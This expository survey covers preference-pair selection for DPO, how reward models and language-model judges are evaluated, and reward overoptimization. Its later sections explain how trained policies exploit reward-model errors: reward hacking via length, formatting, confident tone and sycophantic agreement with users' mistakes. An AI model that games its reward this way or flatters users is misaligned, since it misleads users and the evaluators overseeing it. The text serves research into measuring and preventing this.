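The average alignment potential in the dataset is about 1.3, so all three pairs rank low. The Zulu pair should rank low, because ArmoRM scored the answer "Impis" higher although the summary never gives that name, while the policy's own probabilities favoured the correct reply. Without the absolute values, the pair would have looked extremely valuable, and the multiplying rule would also have favoured it.

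Because the values are absolute, though, the pair would have received the same low value if the label had been right and the policy badly wrong, even though it would then have been the most useful for training. Absolute values also hide the direction of the implicit margin in the sentence game. Huang and colleagues describe the policy as already aligned with that pair, but the policy slightly favours the rejected reply. Their theoretical argument doesn't cover this weakness. They prove that training on the pairs furthest from the target takes less than half as many steps as training on random ones, but they assume that the true reward is known and keep the pairs on which the policy strongly disagrees.

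Every DPO implicit margin is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token instead, as in SimPO. They divided the external and implicit margins by their respective standard deviations and tuned the weight on the implicit one, using values from 0.5 to 5 in different experiments. A low weight ranks pairs almost entirely by external margin, while a high weight mostly favors pairs with small implicit margins.

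To test the metric, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting by either margin alone helped less.

Results were less consistent when the policy also rewrote prompts to create new data. With SimPO, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 41.1% using additional pairs selected by external margin and 43.8% using pairs selected by alignment potential. Gemma's rates were 66.8% and 66.9%, respectively.

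### Two margins as two opinions

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) treat a large implicit margin as a reason to keep a pair. They found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins in UltraFeedback. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. Implicit margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly with each other, so a small model can be used in place of a larger one, but a second small model adds little new information.

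Two external reward models can disagree as well. Deng and colleagues took new completions from a policy and used one strong reward model to pick the pair with the largest margin for each prompt. Many of these pairs were ambiguous under a second reward model with a similar rank on RewardBench. Picking the extremes of one model's scores also picks its largest errors, which another model may not share.

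Their selection method, BeeS, requires support from several sources. They first train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and compute its implicit margins for the whole dataset. Each margin *m* then becomes a value between 0 and 1, and the values are combined as if they were independent probabilities that the label is right:

$$p_i=\frac{\min(\max(m_i,L),U)-L}{U-L},\qquad P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

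They set *L* at −2 and *U* so high that very few margins reach it. Suppose *U* is 18 for both sources. A pair with two margins of 4 gets 0.3 from each source, for a combined value of 0.16. A pair with margins of 9 and −1 gets 0.55 and 0.05, for a combined value of only 0.06, even though its margins also add up to 8. The combined value is useful for ranking pairs, but it is not a literal probability, since it can be as low as 0.16 when both sources clearly support the label.

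In the first test, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. GPT-4 judged the results, and the table gives win rates in percent.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
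| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

BeeS did well on all three, while each margin alone failed to beat random selection on one of them. The results in the first two columns come from 400 test prompts each, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. Deng and colleagues also did not repeat the training runs.

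Pairs with implicit margins near zero did worse than random ones. This seems to contradict the rule that such pairs teach the policy most, but the two margins measure different things. The small model had already learned from a sample of the labels, so its margin measures how well a label fits the rest of the dataset. The implicit margin in the alignment potential comes from the untrained policy and measures what that policy already favours. A pair can have a large margin under the small model and a small one under the untrained policy, and would then be both reliable and new to the policy.

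For larger models, BeeS kept 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the dataset. Across two Llama-3-8B starting models and two versions of UltraFeedback, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than with all the data. The gain was 8.0 points for Mistral-7B but only 0.2 for Qwen-2.5-14B. In a three-round version with new completions each round, keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs raised the final win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.5% to 48.5%.

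Training on large-margin pairs can still damage a policy when a low β lets it move far from the reference model. When Deng and colleagues trained on pairs selected by a single margin with β at 0.01, some answers turned into repeated or chaotic text and win rates dropped by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the chosen completions' log-probability fell from −400 to −1,400, a severe case of likelihood displacement. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented it.

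### Who selected and who judged

| Study | Selected the pairs | Judged the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | ArmoRM, with Skywork as a check | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
| Pan and colleagues | Skywork (27 billion parameters) | AlpacaEval 2, tests with fixed answers or rules |
| Huang and colleagues | ArmoRM, or PairRM in one test, plus the policy's probabilities | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard |
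| Deng and colleagues | Skywork (8 billion parameters) plus a small DPO model | GPT-4, including AlpacaEval 2 |

None of these studies used the selecting reward model as the judge, so their gains don't merely reflect a reward model scoring its own selections highly. But the judges may share preferences with the reward models that selected the pairs. Huang and colleagues defend their absolute values partly by showing that GPT-4 agrees with more of the resulting labels, which favours a filter that matches the preferences of a GPT-4 judge. They also tuned their repeated training rounds on Arena-Hard and reported the best results. Pan and colleagues found a much larger gain in win rate than in mathematics accuracy. On UltraFeedback, replacing chosen completions from the second-lowest of five score tiers with the best ones raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%, but accuracy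 on school mathematics only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

A gain would be harder to interpret if the reward model that selected the training pairs also judged the trained policy. If its score is true quality plus an unrelated error with the same spread, then on average half of the margin between the best and worst samples is error. Many errors are too random for a policy to learn, but if the reward model consistently scored bulleted lists too high, more of the chosen completions would contain lists, and the policy would learn to write more of them. The same reward model would then score the new answers higher, partly because they contained more lists.

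This can happen even if the developer never loads the reward model. The pairs in the public dataset llama3-ultrafeedback-armorm were selected with ArmoRM, so ArmoRM is a training reward model for any policy trained on them with DPO. Filtering the pairs with a different reward model can make that one a training reward model too. In one of the datasets that Deng and colleagues used, the pairs were built with PairRM and then filtered with the help of Skywork, so neither model could serve as a held-out judge of the resulting policy.

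## Whether a higher score means a better model

A policy gain can be far larger than its standard error without the policy having improved. The standard error only covers the luck of which prompts and samples the evaluator drew. Getting from a higher score to a better model takes an argument with three premises:

1. On ordinary completions, the judge's score tracks human preference.
2. The trained policy's completions are still ordinary in this sense.
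3. Nothing has selected those completions for the judge's errors.

If all three premises hold, a policy with a clearly higher score is a better policy. The premise about selection is most doubtful when the judge's scores guided training. The other two can fail even when the judge had no part in training.

### Ranking pairs and ranking policies

To compare a trained policy with its starting model, a judge has to rank the two policies correctly over many prompts. Being right about most individual pairs doesn't guarantee this, and the judge doesn't need to be right about most of them by a wide margin.

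Suppose training has made a policy slightly worse and its answers longer. On 1,000 prompts, people would prefer the policy's answer 400 times and the starting model's 600 times. The table shows how two judges would rate the policy, a noisy one that makes mistakes at random and a biased one that favours long answers.

| | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts where the trained policy is better (400 prompts) | 240 | 392 |
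| Correct verdicts where the starting model is better (600 prompts) | 360 | 420 |
| Pair accuracy | 60% | 81% |
| Trained policy's win rate (true value 40%) | 48% | 57% |

The noisy judge gets two pairs in five wrong and still shows that the trained policy lost, while the biased judge gets only about one in five wrong but puts the worse policy ahead. A judge's win rate equals the true win rate, plus the share of prompts it wrongly awards to the trained policy, minus the share it wrongly awards to the starting model. That is 40 + 24 − 16 = 48% for the noisy judge and 40 + 18 − 0.8 = 57.2% for the biased judge, whose errors almost all favour the trained policy and so barely offset each other.

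If a judge is right with the same probability *a* whichever policy wrote the better completion, its win rate *W* depends on the true win rate *w* in a simple way:

$$W-\tfrac12=(2a-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right)$$

If *a* is above one half, *W* is on the same side of 50% as the true value, but closer to 50%. Detecting the smaller difference takes more prompts, and the number needed grows roughly as 1/(2*a* − 1)². A judge with 60% accuracy needs about 25 times as many as a perfect one, and it takes about 2,400 prompts to distinguish the noisy judge's 48% from 50%. With the biased judge, extra prompts only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

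Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) published results in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that include real cases of both kinds. They took 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Leaving out ties, they checked how often each reward model agreed with the vote. They also used each reward model's preferences to rank the 20 language models that wrote the answers, and correlated this ranking with the one from the votes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, where they trained a policy with each reward model's labels and put it on Chatbot Arena.

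| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Accuracy where the shorter answer won | Rank correlation over 20 models | Arena score of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 54.0% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 45.8% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 56.8% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 54.7% | 0.88 | 1176 |
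| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 62.7% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| Length-only baseline | 59.8% | 6.1% | 0.34 | – |

Skywork 27B had the lowest pair accuracy of everything tested, yet it ranked the 20 models closer to the human ranking than any other reward model in the table did. The baseline, which favours longer answers, agreed with more of the votes than Skywork 27B did but ranked the models badly. Skywork 27B was also about as accurate when the shorter answer won as it was overall, which fits the idea that its mistakes didn't favour the wordier models.

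The 20 models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter chat model to GPT-4o, so a judge could rank most of them correctly without making fine distinctions. A trained policy and its starting model are usually much closer in quality. Skywork 27B was also worse at reproducing the win rates between models than at ranking them. Its correlation for win rates was 0.70, compared with 0.81 for Athene 70B.

Few researchers test reward models directly on whole policies, because they rarely know the policies' true order. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, construct policies whose order is known. They imitate the rejected examples to get a poor policy, then improve it in small steps towards the behaviour in the preferred examples. Under their assumptions, each step provably raises the policy's true value. They grade the reward model by the rank correlation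 between its ordering of these policies and the known one. They tested the method on grid-world navigation and continuous control. It assumes that the preferred examples come from an optimal expert, which is hard to defend for chat data.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy on stored pairs. Their makers usually defend them by showing that reward models with high accuracy also train good policies, but this tests how useful a reward model is for training, not for judging the result. During training, a reward model's errors change what the policy writes next, and so which further errors are possible, whereas a judge only has to get the final comparison right. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on the training process, so a good reward model can look bad because the optimization was unstable.

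In the training experiment, Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of the nine reward models, the answer it scored highest became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine. DPO on the nine resulting datasets produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used. Over six days, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

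The best policy scored 1216, against 1178 for the starting model, a lead that corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The best predictor of a policy's score was its reward model's pair accuracy on human votes. The benchmark's overall correlation with the scores was 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when accuracy was measured on each reward model's weaker categories of prompt. The correlation with RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, was negative.

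How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained with it. Skywork 27B was the best of the nine at ranking models but one of the worst for training, while OffsetBias was the worst at ranking, yet the policy trained with it beat the starting model. Choosing a judge by the quality of the policy trained with it would have led to the wrong choice here. However, with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared 12 measures across 12 domains before singling out the most predictive.

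*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench.

The first test was whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its success at best-of-n. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven test sets, including mathematics, code and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. This task is close to judging, since the answers are fixed and the reward model only has to recognize good ones. But all 16 answers come from the same policy, so the test would not reveal a bias towards one policy's style over another's.

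They then used 17 of their own reward models to train policies with PPO from the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine test sets. The table groups the reward models by how they were made.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
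| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The poor reward models scored low on the benchmark, and most of the policies trained with them did badly. Above about 50, the score no longer helped predict how well a policy would do. Nine reward models whose scores spanned almost 20 points produced practically equal policies. The three reward models with the highest scores were also the best at best-of-n, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting model. Without the three deliberately poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result in these figures is about −0.7. The negative correlation mostly reflects the gap between reward models that matched the policy's model family and prompts and those that didn't, and doesn't mean that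 accuracy does harm.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with three other benchmarks. All of these benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.89 or more across the 17 reward models, so high scores on several of them are not independent evidence that a reward model is good.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts PPO results, and that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to policies of quite different quality. *R-Align* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two generative judges with comparable benchmark scores were each used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

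Some researchers have tried to improve the benchmarks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy wrongly treats all ranking errors as equally harmful, when some hardly affect training and a few even help it. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six dimensions of preference separately and reports a strong correlation with the performance of trained models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests preferences that differ between users, claims a much higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have. All such claims depend on whether the reward models had different base models, since that was enough to break the correlation with PPO results in *RewardBench 2*.

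### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* examines the same gap for judges that write their verdicts as text. The task was creative writing, which has no answer key. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes as the chosen one. This gold reward model agreed with 79% of the vote-derived labels on held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to relabel other story pairs and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those pairs.

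Each size had two kinds of judge. Answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning to output just the letter of the better story. Thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict. The thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size.

Each judge then labeled pairs of new stories while a policy trained on those pairs with online DPO. The gold model compared the policies' stories and gave each checkpoint an Elo rating. In seven of eight settings with matching policy and judge sizes, the less accurate answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. The lead averaged 126 Elo points over all eight settings, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five of them.

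Similarly, one thinking judge's checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. Accuracy still mattered, however. Trained judges reached higher peaks than untrained ones, and larger answer-only judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

Part of the explanation may be that DPO mistakes differ in their effect. For a pair with log-probability margin Δ relative to the starting model, swapping the label changes the gradient of the loss by

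$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The damage from a wrong verdict therefore depends on the pair, and two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they are wrong about different pairs. The trainer also discarded pairs on which a judge's verdicts in the two orders cancelled out, so different judges left different pairs for training. The researchers didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

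It is uncertain whether the higher-rated policies wrote better stories. The gold model is itself an answer-only Qwen3 judge, so it may share biases with the answer-only judges it is compared with. In a check on 40 prompts from each of two settings, a much larger Qwen3 model preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. The researchers call this inconclusive. By the usual Elo formula, the gold model's ratings imply win rates of about 68% and 82% in those settings. Under the larger judge, the win rates were much lower, at 43% and 63%, though the gold model's ratings also have wide intervals.

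The stories also had a fault that the ratings did not reflect. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that compares two answers to one prompt is not given the policy's answers to other prompts, so even a perfect ranking of individual stories would not reveal the repetition. The evaluator has to check for it across prompts.

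### Known biases

A judge's bias affects a comparison of two policies only if they differ in the feature the judge favours. The error in the policy gain is then the size of the bias multiplied by that difference.

Length is the most familiar case. In the figures from Frick and colleagues, InternLM2 7B agreed with 62% of all votes but only 46% of those in which the shorter answer won. For Starling 34B, another reward model, accuracy fell from 63% to 39%. Prompted language models had the same weakness, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% to 53% with one of its two prompts. Nemotron's accuracy rose from 59% to 63%. The drops somewhat overstate the bias, because longer answers are often better, and a judge that takes this into account will do worse on the exceptions.

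*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that an uncorrected reward model's scores stop rising with length after roughly 100 tokens. Padding a two-line answer would raise its score more than padding a two-page one. A straight-line correction fitted to all answers would subtract too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

Formatting is easy to check. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style biases and measures one of them, paragraph bias, by counting line breaks. An evaluator can count line breaks, headings and bullet points in both policies' answers and report the counts alongside the answers' lengths.

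A confident tone can raise a score even when the answer is wrong, as with the fluent but mistaken account of US elections in Bai and colleagues' tests. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, language models tend to write more when they are unsure, because they add hedges, while reward models give confident answers higher scores. A policy that learns to drop its hedges will therefore write shorter and more confident answers. The reward model may then overrate them for their tone, and a length correction would raise their scores further.

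Agreement with the user, often called sycophancy, is harder to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. All five reward models showed a statistically significant tendency to favor agreement with the user, although four recent ones did much better than an older one built on DeBERTa. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the average scores of 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on a substantial share of prompts across different benchmarks and reward models.

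Suppose a judge scores agreeing with a user's mistake 2 points higher than correcting it, and one test prompt in ten contains such a mistake. If training makes the policy agree with 60% of these mistakes instead of 30%, the policy gain rises by only 0.06. The score would improve slightly even though the policy had become twice as likely to confirm a falsehood. Evaluators can catch this only by scoring such prompts separately and checking the answers against the facts.

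Biases can also occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which a detector trained to spot answers that exploit a reward model's length bias also spotted answers that exploit its bias toward agreement, and vice versa. A policy trained to exploit one of these biases also showed more of the other. Longer answers after training are therefore a reason to check for flattery too, and correcting the score for length may not remove it.

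Reward models can also favor answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. Much of this preference should cancel when an evaluator compares a policy with the model it was trained from, since both belong to the same family, but it won't cancel when the policies come from different families.

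### When both answers are good

A benchmark cannot easily establish that a trained policy still writes ordinary completions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on stored pairs may be misleading when the policy's own outputs differ much from them. The outputs may differ because the policy has moved towards text that was rare in the reward model's training data, or because it writes better answers than those in the benchmark.

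Better answers are harder for a reward model to rank. In Bai and colleagues' project, accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. If the errors are evenly spread between the two policies being compared, a fall of that size doubles the number of prompts needed to detect the same difference between them.

Accuracy falls similarly on close pairs in the translation benchmark Gehrmann used to test CometKiwi. The benchmark groups pairs of translations by the difference between their human ratings. Every language model tested was nearly perfect on pairs with a large difference, but on close pairs GPT-4o was right between 61% and 80% of the time, depending on the languages.

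Frick and colleagues also paired a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem from a single model. Such pairs resemble those a judge scores when a policy has changed only a little. Average accuracy over five subjects was 69% for Athene 70B, 61% for ArmoRM and Skywork 8B, and 56% for Skywork 27B. On programming problems, Nemotron was at chance and InternLM2 7B was below it. Similar wording alone doesn't seem to explain the difficulty, since most reward models were about as accurate on a set of similar responses from the voting data as on all the votes.

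The way benchmark makers produce bad answers can make a reward model look better than it is. For their factuality questions, Malik and colleagues tried rejected completions in which a model had made errors naturally, and others in which it had been told to make them. Reward models found the natural errors harder to spot. A trained policy also makes errors naturally, so a benchmark full of deliberate ones will overstate the reward model's accuracy on that policy.

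Their results on exact instructions are especially concerning. Each of these prompts includes a rule, such as answering without the letter u, and only one of four completions obeys it. All four come from the same language model, so their general quality is similar. The best reward model picked the right completion 66% of the time, while INF-ORM and an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model did so only about 40% of the time. Guessing gives 25%. Models like these could easily score the two goldfish poems on their charm, even though only one keeps to the letter g.

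Stronger policies may also make it harder to tell good reward models from bad ones. *RewardBench 2* first considered using more capable models to generate the answers for its best-of-n experiment. Too many of the 16 answers were then correct, so the choice of reward model made little difference and results on different test sets no longer correlated with one another. The experiment therefore used the weaker Tulu model. As a result, the correlation of 0.87 may not carry over to a policy that already gets most questions right.

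The most direct check is to have people compare a few hundred pairs of completions, one from the trained policy and one from the starting model, and measure how often the judge agrees with them. Agreement should be reported separately for the pairs the trained policy won and the pairs it lost. With 300 labels divided as in the example at the start, the biased judge would be right on about 118 of the 120 pairs the trained policy won (98%) and about 126 of the 180 it lost (70%). Its errors would therefore favour the trained policy, which its overall accuracy of 81% would not show.

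## When the same reward model trains and judges

If a reward model was used to train a policy or choose its training pairs, it will usually score that policy higher afterwards, even if the answers are no better. Training favours completions with high scores, and a completion can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training therefore selects partly for the reward model's errors. These errors are included in the policy gain, which violates the assumption that the completions were not selected for the judge's errors.

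### Selecting on error

Suppose a reward model's score for a goldfish poem is the poem's true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 poems scores on average about 2.50 points above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average 1.25 points of that lead are better quality and the other 1.25 are error.

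Gao and colleagues give the general rule. If quality *q* and error *e* are independent and normal with means of zero, the average quality of completions with score *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The table applies this to the best of 16 poems for reward models with different amounts of error.

| Variance of the error | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Share of the gain that is error |
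|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 80% |

The noisiest reward model picks the worst poems, yet its own scores show the largest gain. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result from a best-of-n test, in which three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold reward model scored the Bradley-Terry picks lowest of the three sets.

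Halving every score would remove the inflation in the poem example, and calibrating a reward model on human labels does roughly that. But the correction holds only for text similar to the labeled text, and Bai and colleagues' preference models lost calibration at high scores, the range that training moves a policy into.

In this example, quality still rises however hard one selects. The highest-scoring of 1,000 poems scores 4.58 points above average, and its quality is 2.29 points above average. Independent normal error makes the score exaggerate the improvement but can't make quality fall, which would take a different kind of error.

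### How quality can fall

One possibility is that the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. If a score is the sum of a light-tailed quality and a heavy-tailed error, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under some further conditions, the average quality of completions scoring above a threshold returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

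They also proved that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this when the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance that the starting model's completion scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, for any *t* of at least 1. A policy could give 1% of its probability to completions scoring above 1,000 and otherwise write as before. Its average score would rise by about 15 points, at a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15. If it instead gave 0.001% of its probability to completions scoring above a million, its average score would rise by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003, and nearly all of its answers would be as good as before. With light tails, the possible gain in score shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

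Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores under the larger reward model. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points while adding a divergence of 13.35. This suggests light tails, but the search covered few of the possible sequences, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the reward models' errors.

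Light-tailed errors can still lower quality if they depend on it. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is normal with a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 for mediocre completions, those with a quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The reward model is therefore right on average at every level of quality. Completions scoring above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but for those scoring above 4 it is only about 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre ones with a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to zero as the threshold rises. By the same formula it turns upward again beyond 4 and slowly approaches 1, which is still far from the unlimited gain that independent errors would allow.)

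Errors can also grow as a policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training pairs, so the reward model learns to reward length, even in answers far longer than any in those pairs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) follows this process in a model small enough to compute exactly. The flawed reward overrates two bad outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. As optimization gets stronger, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. It rises early on because the overrated outputs are still rare, so the policy mostly shifts towards outputs that really are better.

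### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure when quality starts to fall. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model in place of human labelers. They scored 100,000 pairs of completions with this gold reward model and always labeled the higher-scoring completion as the chosen one. They then trained other reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

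The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the initial improvement and β sets the strength of the decline. Both have different values for each method and proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Beyond these points, the gold score is lower than the starting model's. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to *d* = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

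The divergence of best-of-n can be calculated from *n*. Let *F* be the share of the starting model's completions that score below a given one. Choosing the best of *n* multiplies that completion's probability by *nF*ⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *F* over the winning completions. The winner's *F* is distributed like the highest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, so log *F* averages −1/*n* and the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is exact only when no two completions tie, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats it as an upper bound. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 6.25, or the best of about 1,400 completions, and choosing from more would make the answers worse.

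To draw the whole best-of-n curve, one doesn't need a new batch of completions for every *n*. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* samples 256 completions per prompt, sorts them by proxy score, and computes how often each would win if one drew *n* of them at random. The completion in position *i* from the bottom wins with probability

$$P_i=\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{256}{n}$$

and weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold score for that *n*. Gao and colleagues used a similar estimator. They chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, which extended the divergence from about 6 to 10. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to data already seen.

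Larger proxies allowed more optimization. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every proxy, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started better. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

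Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning with PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same rise in gold score, but eventually reached a higher gold peak. One therefore cannot use a reward model's best-of-n curve to convert a PPO policy's training score into quality.

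The experiment's main limit is that its gold judge is also a reward model. The judge shares an architecture with the proxies, so it may overrate some of the same answers, and any error they share counts as quality. The decline would then appear later and smaller than it would to human judges. Gao and colleagues mention such correlations as a reason the results might not transfer to human preferences. The experiment also leaves out cases where labelers prefer an answer that only looks right.

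### Newer versions of the curve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data supports, a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They model the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, of which a share *p* is relevant to any given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, no policy can improve on the starting model by more than

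$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

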